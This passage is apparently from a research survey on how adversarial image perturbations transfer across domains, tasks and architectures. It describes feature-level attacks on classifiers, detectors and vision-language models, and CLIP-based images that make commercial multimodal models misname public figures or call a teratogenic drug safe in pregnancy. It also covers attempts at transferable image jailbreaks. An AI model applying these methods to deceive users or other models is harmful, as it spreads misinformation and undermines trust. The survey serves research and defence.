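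The paper's conclusion gives higher rates for this test, about 88% and 72%, but these come from a perturbation limit of 32/255, twice the usual one. Random noise of that size already fools VGG-19 on 61.1% of images. Medical classifiers often start from ImageNet weights. If ChexNet did, the two domains were not fully separate even in this test.

### How Beyond ImageNet Attack works

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite, more practical direction in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Their attacker has ImageNet photographs and classifiers trained on them, but knows nothing about the victim model's training data or classes and cannot query the victim model.

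The attack changes what the generator tries to disrupt. The last layers of an ImageNet classifier separate ImageNet classes, which a classifier of car models does not have. Earlier layers respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, which are useful in many domains. The generator therefore learns to minimise the cosine similarity between the surrogate's responses to the original and altered images at a layer *L* partway through the network:

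$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \cos\bigl(f_s^L(x'),\, f_s^L(x)\bigr)$$

This loss uses no labels, and the attacker doesn't need to know which class the victim will output, only that its prediction is likely to change once these features are gone.

Zhang and colleagues tested the reasoning by attacking different layers of ResNet-152. Attacks on a shallow layer transferred best to classifiers of small pictures of general objects, and attacks on a middle layer transferred best to classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft. The deepest layers were better for attacking other ImageNet classifiers, so an attacker who chose the layer by testing on ImageNet models would probably pick one too deep for other domains.

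Two optional additions address differences that remain. The data-side variant, random normalisation, deals with brightness and contrast. The standard deviation of pixel values in ImageNet, for example, is about twice that in a collection of house-number photographs. During training, the attacker rescales each image before it enters the surrogate:

$$\mathrm{RN}(x) = \sigma\cdot\frac{x-\mu'}{\sigma'}+\mu$$

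Here μ and σ are ImageNet's usual mean and standard deviation, while μ′ and σ′ are random numbers centred on 0.5 and 0.75. With those central values, red pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 become about 0.39 and 0.58, so the surrogate receives an image with much less contrast. The generator has to learn changes that still work under such conditions. With a VGG-19 surrogate and neither random normalisation nor ordinary augmentation, the attack left an average accuracy of 58.7% on birds, cars and aircraft. Random normalisation lowered this to 47.8%, while ordinary augmentation, such as cropping, flipping and mild colour changes, weakened the attack and raised accuracy to 62.3%.

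The model-side variant, domain-agnostic attention, deals with the surrogate's own bias. A layer produces many feature maps, each of which records where in the image one feature appears. On an unfamiliar kind of picture, some maps pick out the object and others respond to the background. Zhang and colleagues average the maps and use the size of the average at each location as a weight:

$$A^L = \frac{1}{C}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{C}\bigl[f_s^L(x)\bigr]_i\right|$$

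where *C* is the number of maps. If most maps respond to the car and a few to the road, the car gets the larger weight. The generator then minimises the similarity of the weighted features, which concentrates its effort on locations where many maps respond.

### Coarse and fine classes

Zhang and colleagues tested seven other datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN (house numbers) are coarse-grained, meaning their classes are easy to tell apart. The other three are fine-grained and contain 200 bird species, 196 car models and 100 aircraft types, respectively. The table gives the victims' accuracy after attacks at 10/255 from a VGG-16 surrogate, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Each fine-grained figure is an average over three architectures. The baseline is Naseer and colleagues' generator, trained on ImageNet images for this comparison.

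| Victim's dataset | No attack | Naseer and colleagues | Beyond ImageNet Attack | With random normalisation | With attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 66.4% | 57.4% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 32.4% | 22.5% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 72.9% | 69.5% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| House numbers | 96.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Birds | 86.9% | 67.7% | 47.9% | 42.5% | 39.5% |
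| Cars | 93.6% | 77.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% | 47.7% |
| Aircraft | 92.1% | 64.4% | 45.4% | 38.2% | 34.7% |

Random normalisation did best on the coarse datasets and attention on the fine ones. Zhang and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The coarse classifiers rescale their input with different constants from those of ImageNet models, and random normalisation imitates this difference. Low-resolution pictures also produce cruder feature maps, which may widen the gap for the attention variant. Whether combining the two additions helped depended on the surrogate.

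The results for coarse datasets vary so much that their average means little. The basic attack removed about 70% of the CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy but only 6% of the house-number classifier's. Knowing that a victim was trained outside ImageNet is therefore not enough to predict how vulnerable it is.

The fine-grained results may partly reflect shared pretraining, because classifiers of bird species and car models commonly start from ImageNet weights. Zhang and colleagues do not say how they initialized their target models, so the table can't show how much of the transfer is due to shared pretraining and how much to features the domains have in common anyway.

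Zhang and colleagues also reversed the attack, using a bird classifier as the surrogate and 5,794 bird images to train the generator. With attention, this attack reduced the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 74.2% to 37.2%, but CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only to 82.9%. They conclude that the attacker needs a large and varied source domain. However, the bird-based attack had both fewer images and a more specialised surrogate, and the test does not show which mattered more.

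### A surrogate trained without labels

In *CDTA* (2023), short for "cross-domain transfer-based attack", Li, Wu and colleagues changed the surrogate and used no generator, optimising each adversarial image separately. They reasoned that training on ImageNet labels ties a network to ImageNet's classes, so a network trained without labels might have more in common with victim models from other domains.

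Their starting point was contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar representations to different views of the same picture. In the version they used, called SimSiam, the training procedure makes two random alterations of a photograph and rewards the network for matching its outputs on both. Li and colleagues made two changes:

- They removed random alterations closely tied to colour, such as conversion to greyscale, because they thought these upset the balance between the network's use of shape and texture.
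- They added a layer that removes fine detail from the input during training, then took it out before the attack.

The attack itself pushes the image's features away from their original values at several layers at once. With *h* for the trained network and *h_l* for its output at layer *l*, it maximises

$$\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert_2}\;-\;\cos\bigl(h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

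Dividing by the size of the original features stops layers with large values from dominating the sum. In each of 30 rounds, the procedure randomly resizes, crops and pads the image, and smooths the update to reduce fine noise in the perturbation.

Li and colleagues trained four victims on each of four datasets, all from random weights. This rules out shared ImageNet pretraining, so their test is stricter on this point than one with victims whose pretraining is unknown. The table gives average success rates at 16/255. Each trial used 500 random test images per victim, and Li and colleagues do not mention excluding images that the victim already misclassified.

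| Attack and surrogate | Comics | Flowers | Birds | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naseer and colleagues' generator | 74.4% | 21.3% | 57.4% | 88.5% |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack with attention | 67.6% | 19.0% | 41.3% | 83.5% |
| Li and colleagues' attack, ordinary ImageNet classifier | 66.6% | 11.3% | 64.8% | 79.5% |
| Li and colleagues' attack, SimSiam network | 26.1% | 6.7% | 17.8% | 40.9% |
| Li and colleagues' attack, their own network | 83.8% | 27.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% |

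The standard SimSiam network, which is trained without labels, was a much worse surrogate than an ordinary classifier. Only the modified version was better than the classifier, so the gain depends on which image details the training preserves, not only on training without labels. The experiment does not show how much each of the two changes contributed.

An attack can evidently transfer between domains without shared starting weights, at least with this larger budget. Flowers are an exception, with a success rate of only 27.8%. The paper does not explain why, but the result suggests that findings for birds or food may not apply to every fine-grained task.

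In Li and colleagues' tests, Naseer and colleagues' generator attack beat the other generator attack, Beyond ImageNet Attack, on all four datasets. Zhang and colleagues had found the opposite. The two studies used different victims and budgets, and Li and colleagues blurred both generators' output, believing this would improve transfer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, blurring had weakened Naseer and colleagues' attack on fine-grained victims with every surrogate. The blur may therefore have made the older attacks look weaker than they are.

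### Guidance from text

*Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Jeong and Yoon, 2024) kept the generator but added a second frozen model, CLIP, for it to learn from. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions to represent images and text in the same space. It gives similar representations to a photograph of a beagle, a sketch of a beagle and the words "a photo of a beagle", so a text description may capture what a class looks like across many domains.

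Their attack, PDCL-Attack, keeps the feature loss of Beyond ImageNet Attack and adds a contrastive term. For each training image, the attacker takes the text of 16 random classes and picks the one least similar to the image. The added term is

$$\lVert \phi'-\tau'\rVert_2^2+\max\bigl(0,\;1-\lVert\phi'-\tau\rVert_2\bigr)^2$$

where φ′ is CLIP's representation of the altered image, τ′ that of the dissimilar text and τ that of the true class's text. For a beagle, the first part might pull the altered picture towards "fire engine". The second part pushes it away from "beagle" until the distance between them reaches 1, after which the term has no further effect. This is an untargeted attack, so it doesn't matter whether the victim has a class for fire engines.

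Yang and colleagues also replaced the hand-written phrase "a photo of a" with 16 artificial word vectors tuned on a few labelled ImageNet pictures per class. The basic Beyond ImageNet Attack left an average accuracy of 51.1% on the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers that Zhang and colleagues had used, with the same VGG-16 surrogate and a budget of 10/255. Adding the contrastive term with a hand-written phrase reduced this to 46.7%, and using the tuned vectors instead reduced it to 43.9%.

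The improvement is about equal to raising the perturbation budget by a little over 1/255. At 9/255, PDCL-Attack left 50.2% accuracy, slightly less than Beyond ImageNet Attack left at 10/255. PDCL-Attack takes about 33 hours to train instead of 12, and it needs labelled images. CLIP's web data probably included many birds, cars and aircraft. If so, part of the gain may come from the attacker's broader data rather than from a better way of using ImageNet.

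### Generator attacks since 2025

In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) returned to surrogates trained without labels. They trained a generator using two vision transformers at once. DINO, which learned by contrastive training, mainly captures the overall shape of objects, while MAE, which learned to fill in hidden parts of images, captures more local texture.

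The generator disrupts internal values that each transformer uses to compute attention, the weights that determine how strongly each part of an image influences the others. It also concentrates on locations where the transformers' attention is high, much as Zhang and colleagues' variant does with averaged feature maps.

With a perturbation limit of 10/255, the joint attack fooled MLP-Mixer on 85.4% of 1,000 images, compared with 78.8% for DINO alone and 56.6% for MAE alone. The older Beyond ImageNet Attack, with a DenseNet-169 surrogate, reached 39.0%. It did better on ResNet-50, where it reached 86.1% and the joint attack reached 81.7%. All these victims are ImageNet classifiers, so the results show that the joint attack transfers between architectures, but not whether combining DINO and MAE also helps against victims from other domains.

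In *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the six blocks that build up most of the perturbation in the usual generator, between its first and last layers. They sorted each block's features into foreground and background and compared the result with the object's true outline, dividing the area of overlap by the total area that the two shapes cover. For Beyond ImageNet Attack, this score fell from 36.2% in the early blocks to 30.2% in the late ones. Jeong and colleagues argue that as the features match the object less closely, the generator puts part of the perturbation on the background, which is less likely to matter to other models.

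Their remedy uses a second copy of the generator, called the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights over the course of training. The averaging smooths out short-lived noise. An added loss penalises the generator when its features in the early blocks differ too much from the teacher's:

$$\sum_{\ell\in\text{early}} w_\ell\,\max\bigl(0,\;\tau-\cos(g_\ell,\,g'_\ell)\bigr)$$

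Here *g* and *g*′ are the features of the generator and the teacher at block ℓ, *w* is a learned weight and τ is a similarity threshold. Once the similarity reaches τ, the penalty is zero and the generator can change the image in other ways. The later blocks are unconstrained. The attack takes no longer to run, because only training uses both the generator and the teacher.

With this addition, Beyond ImageNet Attack reduced average accuracy on the nine bird, car and aircraft victim models to 47.1%, compared with 51.1% without it. The benefit was smaller for attacks that already used CLIP, at about 2.5 points for the earlier GAMA and at most 1 point for PDCL-Attack. Jeong and colleagues suggest that CLIP guidance and early-block consistency overlap because both direct the attack at the content of the image.

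The evidence for their explanation is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. They associate better transfer with steadier overlap scores across the blocks, but Beyond ImageNet Attack has the least steady scores of the six methods they measured, yet transfers far better than Naseer and colleagues' generator. Their addition also made the scores of one method, LTP, less steady.

They also introduced a check on success rates, the accidental correction rate, which is the share of initially misclassified images that the attack corrects. At 4/255, this rate was 14.4%, while the attack success rate, measured on initially correct images, was only 7.9%. The attack still lowered accuracy by roughly 6 points, because the target models had initially misclassified only about 9% of the images. Over all images, the attack corrected about 1.3% and caused errors on about 7.2%.

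One of these methods changes the surrogate and another changes the generator, but both keep the feature-level loss. In their ImageNet benchmark, Wang and colleagues also found such losses highly effective for training generators.

### A like-for-like comparison

Results for several of these methods are comparable because they share the same nine fine-grained victim models, VGG-16 surrogate, ImageNet training images and perturbation budget of 10/255. Li and colleagues used a larger budget and different victims, and Wu and colleagues also used different victims, so their results are not part of this comparison.

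| Attack | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 90.9% |
| Naseer and colleagues' generator (2019) | 69.9% |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack (2022) | 51.1% |
| GAMA (2022) | 48.6% |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack with early-block consistency (2025) | 47.1% |
| PDCL-Attack (2024) | 43.9% |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack with random normalisation (2022) | 43.2% |
| Beyond ImageNet Attack with attention (2022) | 40.7% |

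The strongest entry is from 2022. Yang and colleagues compared PDCL-Attack only with the basic form of Beyond ImageNet Attack, whose attention variant had already done better on the same victims. These results therefore show no clear progress after 2022 for an attacker with this surrogate, although an attacker could probably combine the later ideas with attention or random normalisation. The gap of less than one point between PDCL-Attack and random normalisation is too small to interpret, because results on individual fine-grained victims varied with a standard deviation of up to 2 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated their attacks with five random seeds.

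The choice of surrogate mattered more than most changes of method. Replacing VGG-16 with DenseNet-169 reduced the target models' accuracy under the basic Beyond ImageNet Attack from 51.1% to 29.2%, and adding attention reduced it to 20.7%. On the coarse datasets, however, DenseNet-169 was the worse surrogate, with target accuracy at 66.7% compared with 59.9% for VGG-16, so an attacker who knows nothing about the target's domain cannot tell which of the two to use.

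### The remaining loss against a white-box attack

Zhang and colleagues did not run white-box attacks on the classifiers from other domains. The closest comparison is each generator's effect on its own surrogate, which it had full access to during training. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that the basic attack removes at 10/255. For example, VGG-16 falls from 70.1% to 1.6%, losing 98% of its original accuracy.

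| Victim | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 98% | 91% |
| Six other ImageNet classifiers | 62% | 82% |
| Nine fine-grained classifiers | 44% | 68% |
| Four coarse-grained classifiers | 30% | 22% |

With the VGG-16 surrogate, changing only the architecture reduces the attack's success more than then also changing the domain to birds, cars and aircraft. With DenseNet-169, changing the architecture has little effect, and most of the loss comes from the change of domain. This division is rough because the comparisons use different groups of target models. The true loss might also be larger, since a white-box attack optimised separately for each image could do more damage to the surrogate than the generator does.

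Using several surrogates recovers some of the effectiveness that the attack loses between domains. With attention and an ensemble of four ImageNet classifiers, the attack reduced the accuracy of one bird classifier, SENet-154, from 86.8% to 18.5%, compared with 40.3% when VGG-16 was the only surrogate. The attack largely failed on house numbers, which the classifier still read correctly at least 81.5% of the time with every surrogate and variant that Zhang and colleagues tried.

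## Attacks carried from one task to another

The house-number classifier that withstood attacks from ImageNet surrogates had the same task as those surrogates, giving each picture one label. Two models have a task gap when they produce different kinds of output, such as a label, a set of boxes, a mask or a sentence. Wang and colleagues' survey *Beyond Boundaries* calls attacks across such a gap "cross-task" and lists them separately from cross-domain attacks. In practice the two categories overlap, because models built for different tasks rarely share the same training examples or list of classes. Attacks still often transfer between models with different tasks, mainly when they disturb visual features that both models use.

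### Why a wrong label means little to a detector

An attack on a classifier's output might alter a street photograph so that the score for "bus" falls below the score for "tram". Models built for other tasks produce quite different outputs for the same photograph.

| Model | Output | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "Bus" | A different label |
| Object detector | A labelled box around the bus, each car and each cyclist | An object missed, misplaced, mislabelled or invented |
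| Segmentation model | A class for every pixel | Pixels in the wrong class |
| Model that writes text | "A bus is waiting at a stop" | A false statement |

The last three outputs do not contain the score that the attack lowered. A detector's loss adds errors in the labels to errors in the box positions. In their review of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues note that transfer between detectors depends closely on the outlines of objects, which a classifier can often ignore. Whether a model that writes text fails also depends on the question it is asked. Given an altered picture, it might answer a question about the vehicle incorrectly but still describe the weather correctly.

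All four models take the same pixels as input, so the attacker can submit the picture anyway, but needs a reason to expect the models' gradients to be similar. For feature-level attacks, the reason is the same as for transfer between domains. The victim probably uses many of the edges, textures and shapes that the surrogate detects.

### Dispersion reduction

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, tested this idea with an ordinary image classifier whose labels they ignored. Their attack takes the feature map at one layer *L* partway through the network and makes its values as equal as possible. It measures their spread by the standard deviation:

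$$\min_{x'}\;\mathrm{Std}\bigl(f_s^L(x')\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every input value } i$$

Lu and colleagues compare evening out the values in a feature map to lowering the contrast of a photograph until the objects in it can no longer be told apart. Suppose a feature map has the four values 0, 0, 8 and 0, and a unit in the next layer multiplies them by −1, −1, 3 and −1 and adds the results. The unit's output is 24, a strong sign that the pattern it detects is present. If the attack changes the values to 2, 2, 2 and 2, their average stays the same but the output drops to 0. The output drops in the same way whether the unit helps to choose a label, place a box or fill in a mask.

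More generally, let *a* be the feature values and *w* the weights of such a unit. A small step of size α that reduces the spread changes the unit's output by an amount proportional to

$$-\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

The output falls whenever the weights and the features are positively correlated, as they tend to be when a unit responds strongly. This argument covers only the later layers of the surrogate. To extend it to the victim, Lu and colleagues hypothesize that the early layers of different vision models detect similar simple features. The attacker also can't choose which mistake the victim makes, because the attack weakens responses without replacing them. In the paper's sample pictures, objects mostly vanished from the victims' output.

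Middle layers worked best, as they did for bird and car classifiers in Beyond ImageNet Attack. The perturbation budget limits how much the attack can reduce the spread in layers near the input, and the spread is already small in layers near the output.

The surrogates were three ImageNet classifiers. The victims were five detectors and two segmentation models trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The detection score, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a detector finds more of the objects with the right label and position, and falls when it reports objects that aren't there. The segmentation score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area shared by the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover, then averages over classes. The table gives average scores under attack at 16/255, so lower scores mean stronger attacks.

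| Attack, run for 100 rounds | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier's output | 20.7 | 27.2 |
| Momentum with random resizing | 16.6 | 23.3 |
| Momentum with random resizing and averaging over shifts | 14.7 | 23.9 |
| Dispersion reduction | 12.8 | 20.0 |

Lu and colleagues report that dispersion reduction leads the older attacks by 3.9 points in detection and 5.9 in segmentation, but their averages for the older attacks mix runs of 20 and 100 rounds, while dispersion reduction always had 100. When every attack gets 100 rounds, the lead is 1.9 points in detection and 3.3 in segmentation.

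The older attacks also did considerable damage, although their loss refers only to a class label. Lowering the score for "bus" presumably also damages features that a detector needs to find the bus. Running PGD for 100 rounds instead of 20, with larger steps, lowered the detectors' average score from 31.5 to 20.7, a bigger change than any switch of method in the table produced. Extra rounds often make an attack overfit when it is transferred between classifiers, but Lu and colleagues did not see this across tasks.

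The attacks were also tested on four commercial Google services, with 100 images each. Most of the results were scored against the service's own output for the unaltered images. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, dispersion reduction lowered the labelling service's accuracy to 23% and the object detector's mAP to 32.9. The text-recognition service recognised only 4.1% of words, even though the surrogate had been trained to classify objects. Under the momentum attack with random resizing, it recognised 16.1%.

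### The same backbone in a different task

Lu and colleagues changed the task, the training data and usually the architecture together. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares 11 models fine-tuned on the same driving scenes. Six detect objects, and five perform instance segmentation, which draws a separate mask for each object. Chen and colleagues ran PGD at 16/255 on each model and tested the resulting 1,000 images on all the others. The table gives mAP for some of these pairs, with attacks built on two models that share a ResNet-50 backbone.

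| Victim | Task | Backbone | No attack | Attack built on Faster R-CNN (detection) | Attack built on Mask R-CNN (segmentation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 7.1 |
| GCNet | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

The attack built on the ResNet-50 detector cut the scores of another ResNet-50 detector and a ResNet-50 segmentation model by about 92% each. It cut the score of a detector with the same design but a Swin-T transformer backbone by only 47%. For this surrogate, changing the backbone weakened the attack far more than changing the task. The task did matter when the attack went from segmentation to detection, since the attack built on Mask R-CNN cut the score of a segmentation model with the same backbone by 96% and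 that of a detector by 75%.

Mask2Former is an exception to the pattern that attacks transfer better between models with the same backbone. Attacks built on it lowered the Swin-T detector's score only from 31.8 to 22.4, although the two share a backbone. In the other direction, an attack from the Swin-T detector lowered Mask2Former's score to 7.1, almost the same as the 7.3 from a ResNet-50 detector's attack. The backbone effect in this experiment therefore comes mainly from the ResNet models. Models with the same ResNet may also have started from the same public weights, in which case shared pretraining explains part of the effect. The task gap is also narrow, because Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an added branch for masks.

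Other work on driving and segmentation supports the same conclusion. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! (2025)* reports that attacks transfer better between 3D detectors that share a backbone or that use the same method to convert camera images into a bird's-eye view. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *SegTrans* that a shared task does not guarantee transfer between segmentation models. They attribute the poor results of earlier attacks to differences in the models' features and to the way each model uses the context around a pixel.

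An attack that transfers successfully can still cause different mistakes in the two models. Chen and colleagues counted the objects in each category and found that the attack built on Faster R-CNN caused that model to falsely detect many more riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN did.

### From an image encoder to a written answer

A vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images, usually has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that an attack built on a separate encoder must change the output of the victim's encoder, and that this change must then survive the projector and the language model.

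Researchers built attacks on a CLIP encoder, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, and asked victim models to describe the altered photographs. Another model judged whether each description was wrong. The best attack succeeded on 55.4% of images against LLaVA, which also uses a CLIP encoder, but on only 41.2% against InternVL3 and 39.0% against Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoders differ more from the surrogate.

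They attribute part of the loss to models relying on different areas of an image. When they compared the fifth of the image that mattered most to CLIP with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA, the overlap was 11% of the total area the two covered, about the same as for two random selections. The attack still transferred to LLaVA more than half the time, so two models can apparently share a weakness without attending to the same places. However, attention maps are only a rough guide to what a model uses.

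### Production models that answer in text

The widest gap so far is between public CLIP models and closed commercial ones, whose designs and training data are secret. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) deliberately used a standard PGD attack to alter images so that several CLIP encoders represented them like a different picture or phrase. Six production models that were given the altered images answered as if the images showed something else.

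Their most informative test used photographs of ten public figures. They altered each photograph towards each of the other nine people, which gave 90 images, and asked four models who was in each one. The test excludes GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because they decline to identify people. The table gives success rates over all 90 images at 8/255.

| Model | Named the chosen person | Did not name the real person |
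|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The second column includes any face that a model would have failed to name without an attack. The first column is better evidence of the attack's effect, because a model is unlikely to name one particular wrong celebrity by accident. As with mismatched classes, causing any error was much easier than causing a chosen one.

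At a budget of 4/255, targeted success was close to zero for every model, and at 16/255 it was substantially higher than at 8/255. Same-gender pairs worked better than mixed pairs, but ten people are too few to separate the effect of gender from that of pose or lighting.

In another test, the attack altered eight photographs of historical events to move them towards the phrase "fake news", and each model judged each image five times. The share of answers calling the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview. This is weaker evidence that the phrase itself transferred, because the pictures had been altered and the models could point out the visible noise when asked which of two versions had been manipulated. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show how many of the "fake" answers came from the noise alone.

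Text in the picture was the main obstacle. When the attack altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article and not the words, it failed against every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked on several models, but failed if the question directed the model to the text. For pictures of medicine boxes, the attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255. At that budget, five of the six models repeatedly said that an acne drug that causes birth defects was safe in pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. Long answers also tended to reveal the attack by naming what the model took the picture to show.

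### Whether the perturbation carries a concept

Zhang and colleagues propose that their perturbations carry a concept that both CLIP and the victim model represent, rather than exploiting the exact position of one model's decision boundary. To illustrate this, they optimised a random image to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking". A figure resembling Musk and fragments of the words became visible, and Grok drew a realistic picture of Musk smoking when given the image as a starting point.

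This supports the explanation for large changes, but the demonstration started from noise and had no photograph to preserve. The near-zero targeted success at 4/255 suggests that a change must reach a certain size to carry a concept. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues make a different claim, attributing the transfer to low-level visual representations that many architectures share. Both explanations could be true, but the experiments do not distinguish between them. Outsiders also cannot check how closely the commercial encoders resemble CLIP, or whether they learned from many of the same captioned pictures.

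Attacks built with public CLIP models can also fail. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment (2026)* tested three earlier targeted attacks on six closed models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7. Under a strict threshold for similarity to the target, two of the attacks succeeded at most 0.1% of the time, and the third succeeded between 0.3% and 5.4% of the time. According to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs (2026)*, one likely weakness of older methods is that they match only a summary of the whole image and neglect its local structure.

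### Images tuned to a model's text

Attacks rarely transfer, however, when the attacker optimises an image through the whole surrogate to make the surrogate write a certain kind of text. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried this with more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Every image worked on the model it was optimised on, but almost none worked on any other. Images optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight but transferred no better to other models.

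Sharing a vision encoder did not help the attack transfer either. Training had adjusted only the projector and the language model, so two models with the same encoder computed identical features from the attack image, yet only one gave the attacker's answer. The attack must therefore have failed after the encoder, at the second of the two hurdles.

Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between near-copies. They took models that began with identical weights and gave some of them extra training data. The attack image raised these models' scores, which rate how fully the answers met the attacker's aim, from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The model attacked directly scored 87.5%. The attack did not transfer between copies if only one had a separate first stage of training for its projector. Attacks on eight near-copies at once scored almost the maximum on a ninth, except when the ninth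 had that extra stage.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. An image has hundreds of thousands of adjustable values, so the optimiser can easily find a pattern that works on one model, or on eight, for reasons that don't apply to other models. The researchers also stress that other optimisation methods might have produced attacks that transfer.

### Changing inputs and changing internal values

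*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* offers a more formal explanation, based on its distinction between attacks on inputs and attacks that directly change a network's internal values. In its example, two networks give identical answers but store their features differently. The first computes *w*·φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is its list of *H* features. The second stores the same features rotated by a matrix *Q* and adjusts its weights to compensate. Any change to the pixels affects both answers equally, but a change δ added to the stored features alters the first answer by *w*·δ and the second by *w*·*Q*δ.

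For the most damaging δ of a given length, the share of the damage that carries over is the cosine of the angle between *w* and *Qw*. If the rotation is random, this share averages zero and has a typical size of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With 4,096 features, that is about 1.2%, and half the time the change pushes the second answer the wrong way for the attacker.

Attacks on a network's internal representations usually transfer only when the other network stores its features in nearly the same way. Among 13 versions of one language model, each fine-tuned on different data, the representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and the attacks transferred consistently. Between independently developed models, the similarity was below 0.05, and the attacks mostly failed.

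For vision-language models, the argument is that each projector passes images to its language model in its own format, so to the language model an image resembles a change to internal values more than an ordinary input. Consistent with this, the projectors' output features had little in common across models. The attack did transfer when the researchers bypassed the projector and optimised its output features directly.

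This is too broad as a rule about all images, because the CLIP-based images did fool production models. Those attacks, like dispersion reduction, measure their effect on internal features but change only pixels. Whether an attack transfers probably depends mainly on where it moves the features. Making a picture resemble a photograph of Elon Musk moves its features to a region that any projector trained on ordinary photographs has learned to translate. The features of an image tuned to one model's text can fall entirely outside that region, so the attack depends on how a single projector handles meaningless input.

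### Shared features or a shared task

Together, these experiments suggest that shared features matter more than a shared task. However, a shared encoder helps only if the attack acts on features that the victim uses in a similar way. Even a victim fine-tuned from the surrogate can have gradients that conflict with the surrogate's, as *Bridging the Task Gap (2025)* describes for CLIP and detectors fine-tuned from it.

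Models with similar features usually also share pretraining or much of their data, which weakens all of this evidence. A stricter test would train a classifier and two detectors from random weights on the same photographs, with the classifier and one detector sharing a backbone. If attacks transferred better between the two detectors than between the classifier and the detector with the same backbone, the task would matter more than this view allows. It would also count against this view if attack images made with CLIP were equally effective against a model trained without captions or web photographs, because similar training data could not then explain the transfer.

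## Private fine-tuning of a public model

A model fine-tuned from a public base model shares its pretraining, so an attacker can use the base model as the surrogate. In most experiments, fine-tuning on private data has not made the model different enough to be safe, though its owner may assume it does. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) built attacks on public speech-recognition models and submitted the altered recordings to fine-tuned versions of those models. The average word error rate of the fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

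### The argument from private data

The case for relying on private data has four steps:

1. The attacker does not have the victim's training data.
2. Without those data, the attacker cannot build a surrogate that resembles the victim.
3. Attacks built on a dissimilar surrogate rarely transfer.
4. The victim is therefore safe from transfer attacks.

The data used to fine-tune a model often stays private, as when a clinic keeps its skin photographs in-house, but an attacker may not need it. A small collection of similar examples from elsewhere can be enough. Cong, Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *SW-ProxyCE* on models that interpret EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. Their attacker has a public base model and a few labelled recordings for the same task, none from the victim's training data. The attacks transferred to private models without querying them.

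The third premise holds on average, but a target that resists attacks built on most surrogates may still be vulnerable to attacks built on one of them, as with the deepfake detectors. Mamede and colleagues conclude that keeping the model and its data secret is not enough protection against an attacker who can probe the target.

The second premise is the weakest. It is plausible for a victim trained from random weights, but a fine-tuned victim has a close relative that anyone can download. Suppose the victim consists of a public base model *B*, which turns an image *x* into a list of features *z* = *B*(*x*), and a private last layer *h*, which turns the features into a class. By the chain rule, the gradient of the victim's loss is

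$$\nabla_x L = J_B(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(h(z), y)$$

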